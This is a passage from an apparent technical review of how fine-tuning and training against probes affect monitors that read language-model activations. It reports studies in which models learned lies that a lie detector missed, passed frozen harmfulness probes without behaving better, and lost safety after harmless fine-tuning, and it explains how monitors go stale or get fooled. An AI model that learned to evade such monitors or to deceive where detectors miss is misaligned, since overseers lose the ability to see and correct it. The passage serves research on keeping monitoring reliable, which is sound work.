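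Laubrock also tested how well the joined models could tell true statements from false ones across a wide range of facts. The measure was d′, another way of expressing the AUROC, where 0 is guessing, 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and 2 to 0.92. Apertus scored 1.37 before fine-tuning and 1.60 after it, and every combination stayed within 0.02 of that range. OLMo 2 scored 1.78 and 1.74, and its combinations stayed within 0.08. The mixed pairs did about as well as the matched ones, so this test found no sign of co-adaptation.

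Laubrock trained linear probes on the base model and tested them on the final model, and vice versa. For judgments of truth and of hotel reviews, probes at the last prompt token typically lost between 0.5 and 1.1 d′ in the upper third of the layers. It seems that a probe can lose sensitivity where an old native reader still works. But the two results are not strictly comparable, because the joined checkpoints came from an earlier stage of training than the final models.

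Negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," give the clearest view of a native reader. Fine-tuning raised OLMo 2's score on these from 0.80 to 3.36. On a subset of them, Laubrock copied the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement's tokens into the base model at layer 12. This transferred 82% of the improvement, even though the layers above 12 had not been fine-tuned. The fine-tuned lower layers had started to represent negated statements better, in a form that the base model's upper layers could already use. In Apertus, most of the improvement appeared instead at the tokens after the statement, where the model prepares its answer.

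One of Laubrock's tests did produce a bad mismatch. When Apertus had to judge whether textbook summaries came from a person or an AI, it scored 0.43 before fine-tuning and −0.04 after it. Combining the first eight fine-tuned layers with the old upper layers gave a score of −0.50, worse than either checkpoint. But the reverse combination scored 0.59, better than either. If fine-tuning had moved the feature, both combinations should have done worse. Laubrock also cautions that small disturbances can reorder the texts when a model is so close to guessing.

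Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measured all four combinations across a wider range of models. Let Y be the updated model's preference for its own next token over the base model's, at the first position where the two disagree. With the early layers named first and the late layers second, the interaction is

C = Y(new, new) − Y(new, old) − Y(old, new) + Y(old, old)

In five pairs of base and instruction-following models, replacing the old late layers with the new ones raised Y by an average of 0.76 when the input came from the old early layers, and by 2.44 when it came from the new ones. The difference, 1.68, would be zero if the new late layers had the same effect whichever early layers supplied their input.

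This is good evidence that late layers come to depend on changes in earlier ones, but not that features have moved, because other changes also give a positive interaction. Strengthening both the writer and the reader, as in the second row of the table, gives 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. Learning something new also gives a positive interaction, since only the new writer and new reader together can respond.

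New learning probably explains Zhou's most striking result. Zhou trained two LoRA adapters to give identical answers in formats such as JSON. One set of prompts named the format in plain English, and the other used an invented code such as "::DAX::". The invented codes raised the interaction by 5.56 in Qwen3 4B and by 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B. The old early layers had never learned what "::DAX::" meant, so they couldn't pass on its meaning in any form.

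Not every update creates such a dependence. The late layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B for mathematics, worked almost equally well with input from the old or new early layers, adding 3.43 with the old and 3.28 with the new. Further training on code or biomedical text gave interactions close to zero on general prompts.

Zhou also rotated the activations of each pair of models into the best possible alignment. The interaction hardly changed, from 1.609 to 1.615, so a rotation of the whole stream can't explain the interaction. But the best alignment depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary a lot, so it might miss the movement of one weak feature.

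None of these studies includes a decisive experiment. Such an experiment would start with an update that breaks a harmfulness probe but leaves the model's refusals unchanged. Researchers would then cross the checkpoints from before and after the update on harmful prompts, with and without a connector.

### High similarity and large drift

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about what harmless fine-tuning does to safety features. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* finds that training a model on finance data raised the success rate of attacks from 4.5% to 81%. The average CKA similarity between activations before and after training stayed above 0.988, so the paper locates the failure in the output rather than in the representations. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* measures how much of the change in three guard models lay within their "safety directions". It reports ratios of 0.51 to 0.77 and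 concludes that fine-tuning damages the representations themselves.

Let X and Y be the activations of the two checkpoints for the same inputs. In the form that Bansal and colleagues give,

CKA = ‖Cov(X, Y)‖² / (‖Cov(X, X)‖ · ‖Cov(Y, Y)‖)

where Cov is a matrix of covariances and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Because CKA ignores rotations, it stays at exactly 1 if an update moves harmfulness to an empty direction, although a frozen probe then fails completely. CKA can also miss a loss. If activations vary equally along 50 directions and an update erases one of them, CKA is √(49/50), or about 0.99. An average of 0.988 is therefore compatible with re-encoding and even with the loss of a safety feature.

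The ratio in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* divides the average length of the change within 32 chosen directions by the average length of the whole change. It can therefore be 0.77 even if the activations have hardly moved, so both papers' figures could come from the same update. The change is still concentrated in those directions, since a random change in a model with 4,096 dimensions would give a ratio of only about 0.09.

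These directions are probably not specific to safety, though. Most of them are the directions in which activations varied most among 38 harmful and 20 harmless prompts, and that variation can come from topic or wording. Only the difference between the two groups' average activations is directly about harm. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* also finds, in five Llama and Qwen models, that directions that strengthen safe behavior also strengthen useful behavior. Ordinary learning could therefore cause a large drift along these directions.

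*When Safety Geometry Collapses* also reports CKA, and its values of 0.83 for two of the guard models are clearly lower than 0.988. The difference may come from where CKA was measured. The paper used the last token at the final layer, where the model forms its answer. In three model families, Laubrock found values between 0.97 and 0.999 on the tokens of the text being judged, but medians of only 0.65 to 0.85 at the answer position. Laubrock adds that CKA is biased upward when researchers compute it from a few hundred texts in thousands of dimensions. High values are therefore weak evidence that two sets of activations match.

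Granite Guardian is the guard model whose CKA fell to zero. Its activations for harmful and harmless prompts became almost identical, and its answers to all 20 test prompts were neither refusals nor harmful replies. Because the training took only about 190 steps with a rank-8 adapter, such a complete collapse looks to me more like a broken model, perhaps from a numerical fault, than a moved feature.

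Another guard model, WildGuard, refused 7 of the 20 prompts before fine-tuning and 1 after. But relative to their spread, its activations separated harmful from harmless prompts as well as before, so its late layers seem to have stopped using information that was still available.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reach the same conclusion about general chat models. They fine-tuned a safety-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless examples, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0% to 86%. Retraining on ten safety examples brought it back to 0%. Without retraining, making the model begin its answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced the rate from 86% to 35%. A model could hardly relearn what counts as harmful from ten examples, so most of that knowledge must have survived the first fine-tuning.

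The paper's other main result is that copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the safe model's preference for refusing. This is less informative than it sounds, because only a rescaling step and the output head come after that layer, so the copy would carry over almost any difference between the models, wherever it arose.

In these cases the model still represents the feature but no longer shows the behavior that depended on it, which is the reverse of silent re-encoding. A harmfulness probe might keep working on a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests.

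### Directions that the model doesn't use

A probe may read something that none of the model's own readers use. Suppose the first coordinate of a toy model encodes harmfulness and the second encodes the length of the request. The harmful requests in the probe's training set happen to be long, with activations of (1, 5), while the harmless ones are short, with activations of (0, 0). A probe that points from the harmless average to the harmful one has the direction w = (0.20, 0.98). It separates the examples perfectly, but almost all of its score comes from length.

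Now suppose an update moves length to a third coordinate. Long harmful requests become (1, 0, 5), and their score on the frozen probe falls from 5.1 to 0.2. A native reader that uses only the first coordinate responds as before, because harmfulness has not moved.

Researchers often check a direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations and looking for a change in behavior. The misleading direction w passes this check because adding 5.1 times w raises the first coordinate by 1, which is enough to set off the native reader. Steering shows that a large push along w can change behavior, but not that the model normally relies on w.

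A stricter check removes the direction by replacing h with h − (w · h)w. This moves a short harmful request from (1, 0) to (0.96, −0.19), which barely changes the native reader's response, so the model evidently wasn't relying on w. The check needs prompts in which harm and length aren't correlated, because for a long harmful request at (1, 5) it removes both harm and length. Even if removing w has little effect, the result isn't conclusive, since later layers may restore what the researchers removed.

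In Laubrock's results for the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, probes separated true negated statements from false ones without error, but steering along the separating direction had no clear effect on the models' answers. After fine-tuning, steering had a clear effect. The steering test was weak in the base models, where even the direction that should have worked best beat only some of the control directions.

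Laubrock also fine-tuned OLMo 2 with rank-16 LoRA on 20,000 conversations plus about 2,000 questions asking whether a person or an AI wrote a news text. In one version, the answers to these questions were random. Before training, probes could tell almost perfectly whether a person or an AI wrote a newspaper text, but the model's own answers were close to guessing. After training, the model's answers were still close to guessing, and probes at the last token lost 0.86 d′ in the upper layers when Laubrock moved them between the old and new models. The model's answers didn't depend on the feature before or after training, so they give no evidence that the model's own readers followed it.

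### What holds a code in place

Where native readers rely on a feature, they limit how far it moves, and more readers limit it more. Suppose one writer and n readers have weight vectors of equal length that point in the same direction, and training on something else turns the writer by 30 degrees. Further training on the feature then realigns them. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, their turns during this realignment must cancel out when weighted by squared length, as in the earlier toy network. If the lengths stay equal, the vectors meet at 30/(n + 1) degrees from the old direction, which is 15 degrees with one reader and 3 degrees with nine. If the update doesn't train the readers, the writer has to return all the way to the old direction.

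This calculation assumes that the update's data involve the feature and that every reader uses it. The same rule doesn't hold exactly for Adam, so the numbers are only a guide.

A LoRA adapter generally can't rotate the whole stream, because the embedding matrix and output head usually stay frozen and the adapter's rank is too low. A rotation by Q would turn every matrix W that writes to the stream into QW, a change of (Q − I)W. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, this change generally has rank 4,096 for a large matrix. A rank-16 adapter can only make changes of rank 16 or less, which is enough to turn at most eight planes out of 2,048. Even a quarter turn in eight random planes would turn a typical probe direction by only about 5 degrees. Adapters in different layers can change different directions and together alter activations in hundreds of dimensions, but these changes don't form a single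 rotation that all the readers could undo.

Rotation of the whole stream can't explain why Duan's probes failed under LoRA, although this is inferred from the algebra, not measured. The adapters could still have moved the monitored features individually, or the probes may have failed without the features moving at all.

In the earlier two-cloud example, suppose fine-tuning adds activity along a direction 84 degrees from the probe's. This activity varies from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation ten times that of the clouds. About a tenth of it shows up in the probe's score, which lowers the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.93. A refit probe can avoid the added activity by turning about 6 degrees, which restores the AUROC to 0.98. Duan's refits recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, which added activity of this kind would explain as well as re-encoding would.

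Laubrock's LoRA runs suggest where such activity might arise. Probes on the text tokens transferred between the old and new models with almost no loss, while probes on the last token, the only one Duan read, lost up to 2.1 d′ on newspaper texts. A simple way to tell the two explanations apart is to compare the difference between the average harmful and average harmless activations before and after the update. Re-encoding changes the direction of this difference, while unrelated new activity does not.

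Small adapters also seem to preserve safe behavior, at least when the training set is small. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 harmless examples, full fine-tuning raised the success rate of attacks from 6% to 75%, but with LoRA the rate was only 2%. With 5,000 examples, the rate with LoRA reached 45%.

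## What happens when the probe takes part in training

The training updates discussed so far did not use the probe's score. Developers have a reason to use it, because a probe may detect misbehavior that isn't visible in the output. A deception probe, for instance, could help teach a model honesty when human graders can't tell that an answer is false. But developers would then be training the model against the same probe they use to check it.

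A probe can have four positions in relation to training:

- It can stay outside, so that no training step depends on its score.
- Its scores can select the examples that the model trains on, or the checkpoint that developers keep.
- Its score can be part of the loss while its own weights stay frozen.
- Its score can be part of the loss while developers keep refitting it to the changing model.

### From bystander to receiver

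Suppose the spy in the lantern example can now fine the sexton and Revere an amount f whenever he reports that the British are coming by sea, and that he makes no report when the lanterns carry no information. The sexton again has three lanterns, and land and sea are equally likely. The pair's average payoff is then:

| Sexton's signals (land; sea), with Revere's rule to match | No fines | Fines from a frozen spy | Fines from a spy who relearns the code |
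|---|---|---|---|
| one; two (the original code) | 1 | 1 − f/2 | 1 − f/2 |
| one; three | 1 | 1 | 1 − f/2 |
| always one | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Without fines, the first two codes are equally good. Against a frozen spy, even a tiny fine makes the second code better, and the players can use the spare lantern to switch to it without losing a night. Training then favors re-encoding the feature. If the spy relearns the code after every change, the players gain nothing by switching. They can still avoid the fine by pooling, which means sending the same signal in both cases. Once f exceeds 1, they lose less by being wrong half the time than by paying the fine.

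The table leaves out an important option for language models. Training can also lower the penalty by improving the model's behavior, which is what developers want. The sexton can't control how the British come, but whether an answer is harmful or dishonest depends on the model that writes it. The theory doesn't predict which of these changes will happen. That depends on how much each would increase the rest of the loss and how easily small steps can reach it.

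Selection acts on the model less directly. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a study from Goodfire, an interpretability company with a stake in this kind of training, separate two ways in which a score can change a model. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes text y, and s the probe's score for that text. In simplified form, the gradient of the average score is

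∇E[s] = E[s · ∇log p(y)] + E[∇s]

The first term changes which texts the model writes, while the second changes the activations that a given text produces, so only the second directly pushes the model to re-encode the feature. The second term is absent when developers use probe scores to select training data, because the texts and their scores are fixed before training starts. Developers can also drop it in reinforcement learning by treating the score as a plain reward, or make it zero by having the probe read activations from a frozen copy of the original model. In all three cases, the theory predicts little extra pressure to re-encode the feature, but the model can still learn to write texts that the probe misjudges.

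Developers who reject checkpoints on which the probe fails protect the encoding it reads. If they instead keep the checkpoint on which the probe raises the fewest alarms, they may select one on which it has stopped working. The selection pressure is weak in either case, since choosing one checkpoint out of 32 supplies at most five bits of information.

### Detectors that label the training data

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied training in which a lie detector helps select which responses are rewarded. They built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They assumed that cheap human labelers prefer the lie unless the detector flags it. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, the truth 1, and a detected lie −1. The detector was a linear probe on a middle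 layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It always read the original model's activations, so training couldn't change how the features it read were encoded.

If the detector catches a share t of all lies, the average lie earns

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

The average reward for a lie is higher than the reward for the truth only if t, the share of lies that the detector catches, is below one third. Yet Cundy and Gleave's models became dishonest even with much better detectors, lying in more than 85% of their answers when t was below about 0.7. The models were trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's answers to each question. With a detector that caught 57% of lies, the average lie would have earned only 0.29, but a lie that the detector missed still earned 2. By trying many answers, the models found lies that the detector missed.

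Direct preference optimization (DPO) gave models less opportunity to explore, because it trains a model on fixed pairs of a better and a worse answer without letting it try answers of its own. Models trained this way lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

The strength of regularization also affected how often models lied. The GRPO objective subtracts β times the KL divergence between the trained model and a reference model, which penalizes the trained model for departing from the reference. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and raising β brought lying toward zero. This matches the direction of the effect in theory, where the best model under this objective multiplies the reference model's odds of an undetected lie, relative to the truth, by e^(1/β), or about 22,000 when β is 0.1 and 2.7 when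 β is 1. Real training may stop well short of this optimum.

With a detector that caught about 91% of lies, the models stayed mostly honest and β mattered much less. GRPO needs a reward model, a network that learns from the labelled pairs to score new answers, and Cundy and Gleave think theirs had not learned from the few lies that the detector missed. When they used a more powerful reward model, the trained models generally lied more at the same detection rate. So part of the honesty came from the reward model's imperfect learning, and Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn from fewer examples.

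They recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, but catching more lies also raises more false alarms. Their detector caught about 68% of lies at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 91% at a rate of 1%. Developers who tolerate very few false alarms would end up with the lower detection rate, which is the setting that produced dishonest models.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested selection and a frozen probe in the loss on the small model Gemma 3 1B. For selection, the model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, and the replies that a probe scored least and most toxic formed a pair for DPO. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%. After training, the probe still had an AUROC of 0.977, and newly trained probes reached 0.926. In the second experiment, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the frozen probe's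 score to the loss. This reduced toxic replies only from 38% to 35%, and the probe's AUROC was between 0.942 and 0.958, compared with 0.974 without the penalty.

The ordering fits the theory, since the probe lost some accuracy when a gradient passed through it and almost none when it only selected data. But Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies. Fresh probes also reached only 0.770 when an ordinary text classifier picked the pairs and no probe was involved, which suggests a lot of noise.

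### Training against frozen and updated probes

Libon and colleagues (2026) give the fullest comparison of the last two positions in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. They used probes as the only signal for making models safer, a method they call probe-guided fine-tuning. For harmfulness, they started with Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusal behavior they had removed. Both readily answer harmful requests. For honesty, they used Qwen3 14B, a model that reasons before it answers.

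They fitted the harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from the public dataset BeaverTails. Some runs used a single linear probe. Others used a set of 16 probes on nonlinear features of the activations, which flags a token if any one of the 16 does. At each training step, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless requests, the probes scored every token of its answers, and the researchers updated a LoRA adapter to reduce

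loss = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_k max(0, 1 + z_k(h_t)) + β · KL(p_base ‖ p_new)

Here T is the number of tokens and z_k(h_t) is the k-th probe's score for the activations at token t, with positive scores meaning harmful. A score of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1.5, a score of −0.4 gives a penalty of 0.6, and a score of −1 or lower gives no penalty. The second term, the KL anchor, penalizes changes in the model's predictions on ordinary harmless conversations.

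Libon and colleagues compared freezing the probes, continuing to train them after every model update, and replacing them with new ones fitted from scratch. Refitting required no new labels, because the researchers ran the same labelled answers through the current model each time. Training took at most 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty.

They then tested the models on 40 new harmful requests, with another model rating the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1. They also fitted fresh linear probes to the finished models. In each cell, the first number is for training with the single linear probe and the second for training with the set of 16:

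| Probes during training | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | AUROC of fresh probe, Mistral | AUROC of fresh probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61; 0.67 | 0.53; 0.63 | 0.88; 0.85 | 0.90; 0.87 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06; 0.01 | 0.22; 0.05 | 0.87; 0.85 | 0.90; 0.87 |
| Refitted from scratch | 0.09; 0.05 | 0.10; 0.22 | 0.88; 0.84 | 0.90; 0.86 |

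When the probes were frozen, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 for every model and probe type on the 100 prompts used to track progress during training. Models optimized against a fixed detector can learn to pass it without behaving better. The feature was still present, since fresh probes separated harmful from harmless answers about as well as before. As in Shire and Kim's tests of ordinary updates, the main problem was the old threshold.

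Continuously updated probes greatly reduced harmfulness, and their directions turned by up to about 90 degrees during training. In the two-cloud example, a frozen probe would do no better than guessing after a 90-degree turn. The comparison with frozen probes doesn't show that refitting caused the feature to move so far, because a frozen probe can't turn and so doesn't measure how far the feature moved without refitting.

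As in the lantern table, a frozen probe stopped giving a useful signal and an updated one didn't. But there is a simpler reason why updating helped. Once a frozen probe's loss reaches zero, its gradient is also zero, so it no longer changes the model's behavior. Each refit can raise the loss again, which lets training continue. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the gradient lasting longer rather than from the probe following the code.

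The experiment was also an easy case in one respect, because nothing in the loss rewarded harmful answers and the model could stop giving them without increasing its loss. In Cundy and Gleave's setup, by contrast, an undetected lie received twice the reward of a truthful answer.

Libon and colleagues measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answer it gives when asked plainly. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a linear probe, 0.70 with the 16 nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear probes. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same 100 prompts to choose the best checkpoint and to report its score. The harmfulness results in the table don't have this problem.

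*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, an abstract from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, is probably an earlier version of the longer paper, not a replication of it. Both have the same kinds of starting model, the same KL anchor, the same three ways of handling probes and the same main findings. The abstract reports that fresh probes still worked at every layer. The longer paper adds that some later layers became harder to read when the researchers refitted the probes from scratch during training.

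### What the models did instead

The safer models rarely refused harmful requests. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses in the best checkpoints from continuous updating. The Llama model answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish". Other responses looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, and many were broken text, such as a single repeated sentence or a list of numbers. Broken text was especially common in Mistral.

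This happened because the probe's loss penalizes activations that look harmful but doesn't specify a good answer, so gibberish satisfies it as well as a polite refusal does. A low harmfulness score therefore partly reflects lost competence on these prompts. General ability held up better, and the selected checkpoints kept at least 95% of their original performance on three standard benchmarks. In the honesty runs, Qwen's answers stayed coherent and often challenged the false premise of a request.

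The improvement in safety also disappeared easily when Libon and colleagues fine-tuned four of their probe-trained Llama models on 400 harmless conversations. The harmfulness of one rose from 0.09 to 0.83, and the other three also lost their safety. The same fine-tuning raised the harmfulness of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had ordinary safety training, only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the new training overrode a small adapter. Whatever the cause, a developer who trains with a probe and then removes it from the loss can't count on the safer behavior lasting through the next update.

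### When the feature does merge

Libon and colleagues found no pooling in their language models, but Fel and colleagues found it in an image model they trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land. To keep the model from relying on the background, Fel and colleagues found the direction v that encoded the background and added a penalty along that direction.

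When v stayed fixed, the background moved to another direction during training, as the lantern table predicts for a frozen spy. The team then recomputed v every 100 steps. What happened next depended on the form of the penalty. Let h be the activation vector and g the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to h, so that g · v measures how strongly the output responds to the background. The team compared these two penalties, among others:

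(g · v)² and (g · v)²(h · v)²

The first falls to zero only if the later layers stop using the background, while the second also falls to zero if the activations stop encoding it. Water and land backgrounds stayed distinct in the activations with the first but merged with the second, and at the last layer even a refitted nonlinear probe could no longer tell them apart.

In signaling terms, the first penalty applies to the receiver's use of the signal, while part of the second applies to the signal itself, as does a loss on a probe's score. Developers who want a model to stop acting on a feature, but still want to monitor that feature, therefore have a reason to penalize the model's use of it. This would be the wrong goal for harmfulness, since a model has to use that feature to refuse.

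Fel and colleagues also penalized use in a language model, adding the second kind of penalty to the preference training of OLMo 3 7B. They applied it along a direction for sycophancy, the tendency to give in when a user wrongly disputes an answer. The feature didn't merge in this experiment. The AUROC of the original direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted linear probe separated the test examples perfectly throughout.

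Their reinforcement learning experiments support the distinction between the two terms of the gradient. Letting the gradient pass through the probe's score badly damaged the original probe, even where training reduced cheating on tasks. Without that gradient, the original probe stayed largely reliable. In both cases, a refitted linear probe could still detect the behavior.

They also returned to Libon and colleagues' harmfulness task and tested a fixed direction as a reward, applying it to activations from a frozen copy of the original model. This led to less harmful models than continuously updated probes did at the same level of general ability, and it left harmfulness easier to monitor. So a probe can give a useful training signal without being updated as the model changes, if it reads activations that training can't alter. But Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model,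 and their results show that this doesn't fix the detector's own mistakes.

### The dispute over training on model internals

In March 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, quotes the argument that developers may train a model on its output, but never on the technique they use to analyze how it arrived at that output. Developers rely on that technique to detect misbehavior, the argument goes, and training on it would teach the model to defeat it.

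The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda took a different view in February 2026. According to Libon and colleagues, he holds that the benefits of such training and its risks to interpretability tools both deserve more empirical research. One argument for this research is that all training optimizes an imperfect proxy for good behavior, and activations aren't obviously a worse one than text. Some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, may even be easier to specify inside the model. Interpretability also includes many techniques, and one may fail while others keep working.

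Opponents reply that developers need at least one detector that they have never used in training. They also fear that companies will adopt a method that seems to work before anyone has shown that it leaves the other detectors working.

Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about language models but defends a design modeled on the brain, in which beliefs and desires are separate and trained in different ways. An interpretability tool would read the beliefs, and its output would affect only the desires, so no gradient would directly change what the tool reads. In a later note, Byrnes concedes that if a deceptive plan arises by chance and the tool misses it, the reward will still reinforce it. The experiments had similar results. Without a gradient through the score, Fel and colleagues' original probe mostly kept working, and Cundy and Gleave's models learned the lies that the detector missed.

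Mowshowitz's warning holds up well for the probe used in training, since a frozen probe in the loss can become useless within 50 steps. The broader claim, that developers will rapidly lose their ability to see what is going on, has so far failed for simple features of language models, because refitted linear probes kept finding them. Some supporters of the research worry most that repeated refitting might eventually make a feature unreadable to any probe. Libon and colleagues' runs show little sign of this except in the harder later layers, but those runs were short. The merged backgrounds in the bird classifier show that it can happen.

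The researchers who fitted these fresh probes knew which feature to look for and had labelled examples of it, which people monitoring a real model may not. For harmfulness, the main test used written answers from BeaverTails, and a probe can recognize many of those from their vocabulary alone. For honesty, the fresh probes reached 0.98 to 0.99 on examples in which a prompt had instructed the model to deceive. On MASK, where the model lies under pressure, a probe fitted on those examples was already weak before training, scoring 0.73, and fell only slightly afterward, to between 0.69 and 0.72.

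A refitted probe can also score well when monitoring has failed. Suppose a model has 100 equally common ways of deceiving people, and a probe catches 90 of them. Training against the probe removes those 90. Deception has fallen by 90%, which is a real improvement, but the probe now catches none of what remains, even though no feature has moved or merged. A fresh probe fitted on labelled examples of the original 100 would still score well, because most of its test cases are kinds of deception the model no longer produces. To catch the other ten, developers would need examples of them, and the probe used in training can't find any.

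## Realigning, refitting and replacing probes after an update

Refitting a stale probe takes labelled examples, but realignment may repair it without them if the feature has only moved. Developers run the same prompts through the old and new checkpoints, learn a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and apply the frozen probe to the mapped activations. Neuroscientists realign the signals of brain-computer interfaces in much the same way.

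### Mapping new activations back to the old ones

Let h_i be the old model's activation vector for prompt i, and h′_i the new model's vector at the same layer. Least squares chooses the matrix A that minimizes

Σ_i ‖A h′_i − h_i‖²

If the new activations vary in every direction, the solution is

A = (Σ_i h_i h′_iᵀ)(Σ_i h′_i h′_iᵀ)⁻¹

The frozen probe computes w · (A h′) + b. The map can also include a constant vector, which corrects a shift in the average activation.

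In the toy model from the first section, an update moved harmless requests from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and harmful ones from (2, 1) to (1, 2). The frozen probe, with w = (1, 0) and b = −1, then scored both at 0. Given one prompt of each kind, least squares finds the map that swaps the two coordinates. Applying this map returns the probe's scores to −1 and +1, even though the fit used no labels showing which prompt was harmful.

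A stricter version, called Procrustes alignment, allows only rotations and reflections. *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) gives the formula A = UVᵀ, where U and V come from factoring M = Σ_i h_i h′_iᵀ as USVᵀ. Here U and V are rotations or reflections, and S only stretches along the axes. In the toy model, this gives the same swap.

Because a rotation can't stretch or discard anything, Procrustes alignment can't correct a change of scale or remove activity that the update added. In an earlier example, added activity at 84 degrees to the probe's direction lowered the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.93. Procrustes alignment would leave it at 0.93, while least squares would restore it to about 0.98. Trying both maps therefore helps distinguish a feature that has moved from one that new activity obscures.

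This flexibility means that least squares needs far more data. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, A has nearly 17 million entries. With fewer than 4,096 pairs of activation vectors, least squares can usually fit the pairs exactly, even if the vectors are paired at random. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a similar point about claims that different models have converged, since a flexible enough linear map can make agreement on a small sample nearly trivial. Developers therefore have to test the map on prompts they left out of the fit.

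The realigned probe's score, w · (Ah′) + b, equals (Aᵀw) · h′ + b. If A is fitted by plain least squares, Aᵀw is exactly the weight vector that a linear model would learn if trained the same way to predict the old value of w · h from the new activations. Realignment is thus a kind of refitting that uses the old probe's scores as labels. It also copies the old probe's mistakes, so an attack that the old probe missed will probably still get through.

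### Duan's repair experiment

Duan found in a benchmark that fine-tuning often makes probes stale, and also tested repairs. Duan fitted one realignment map for each combination of model, update and layer, using unlabeled prompts outside the test set. If realignment wasn't enough, Duan planned to recalibrate the scores, then train on a few labels, and finally refit the probe completely.

Of 216 cells, 105 were not stale enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, so none needed labels. The privacy monitor accounted for 51 of the repairs, harmfulness for 27, high stakes for 24 and refusal for 9.

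A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70, so a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71. Typical results were much better than this generous definition required. The privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and the best label-free method brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The harmfulness probes returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951.

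Duan also tried random rotations and maps fitted to shuffled pairs, in which the old and new activations came from different prompts. Both made the probes perform much worse than they did without any repair. The repairs therefore depended on the real correspondence between the two checkpoints' activations.

The experiment measured only AUROC, so it provides little evidence about how a probe performs at a given threshold. It also couldn't show any benefit from recalibration, because standard recalibration methods keep the scores in the same order and so can't change the AUROC. Developers who realign a probe still have to check its false-positive rate and recall at the threshold they use.

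### When the prompts leave out harmful cases

If the developers of the toy model fit the map on harmless prompts alone, their only data is the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1). The smallest map that fits this pair sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and everything along the second coordinate to zero. It makes no error on the harmless prompts, but it also sends a harmful request at (1, 2) to (0, 1), so the probe scores the request at −1, the same as a harmless one. Procrustes alignment has two solutions. With one, the probe correctly scores the harmful request at +1, and with the other, it scores the request at −3. Both solutions fit the harmless prompts equally well, so the developers can't use those prompts to choose between them.

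Ordinary traffic has nearly the same problem. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 5,000 contains about five harmful requests. Developers should therefore include many harmful prompts. To do this they need some knowledge of what is harmful, even if nobody labels each prompt.

Lee and Kondor looked for a way to tell, without labels, when a safety probe might fail after being moved to a different language model. They built a map covering only the directions used by a set of existing probes, then measured how much of a new probe's direction lay within those directions. For privacy violations this was about 1%, and the restricted map gave an AUROC of 0.68 on Qwen 2.5 3B, compared with 0.95 for a map of the full activations. They count the full map's success as a hidden risk, because only labelled data could have confirmed it. That is a fair concern about untested probes,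 although the full map did work better here.

No map can restore a merged feature, because the requests it used to distinguish now produce the same activations. If harmful and harmless requests both produce (2, 1), least squares sends both to (1, 1), halfway between their old positions, and the probe scores both at 0. In a real model the failure may be harder to see. If the harmful prompts in the alignment set tend to be longer than the harmless ones, least squares can partly rebuild the old score from length. The realigned probe would then do well on similar prompts without detecting harm, so the test set needs harmful and harmless prompts that match in length, topic and vocabulary.

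### Describing an example by its angles to others

Another approach makes the probe's input less dependent on the coordinates. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, proposed choosing a fixed set of examples, called anchors, and describing every other example by its similarity to each of them. With k anchors, the description of example x is

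r(x) = (cos(h_x, h_1), …, cos(h_x, h_k))

where h_j is the activation vector of anchor j and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If an update rotates every vector by Q, then (Qh_x) · (Qh_j) = h_x · h_j and all lengths stay the same, so r(x) doesn't change. Multiplying every activation by the same positive number doesn't change it either.

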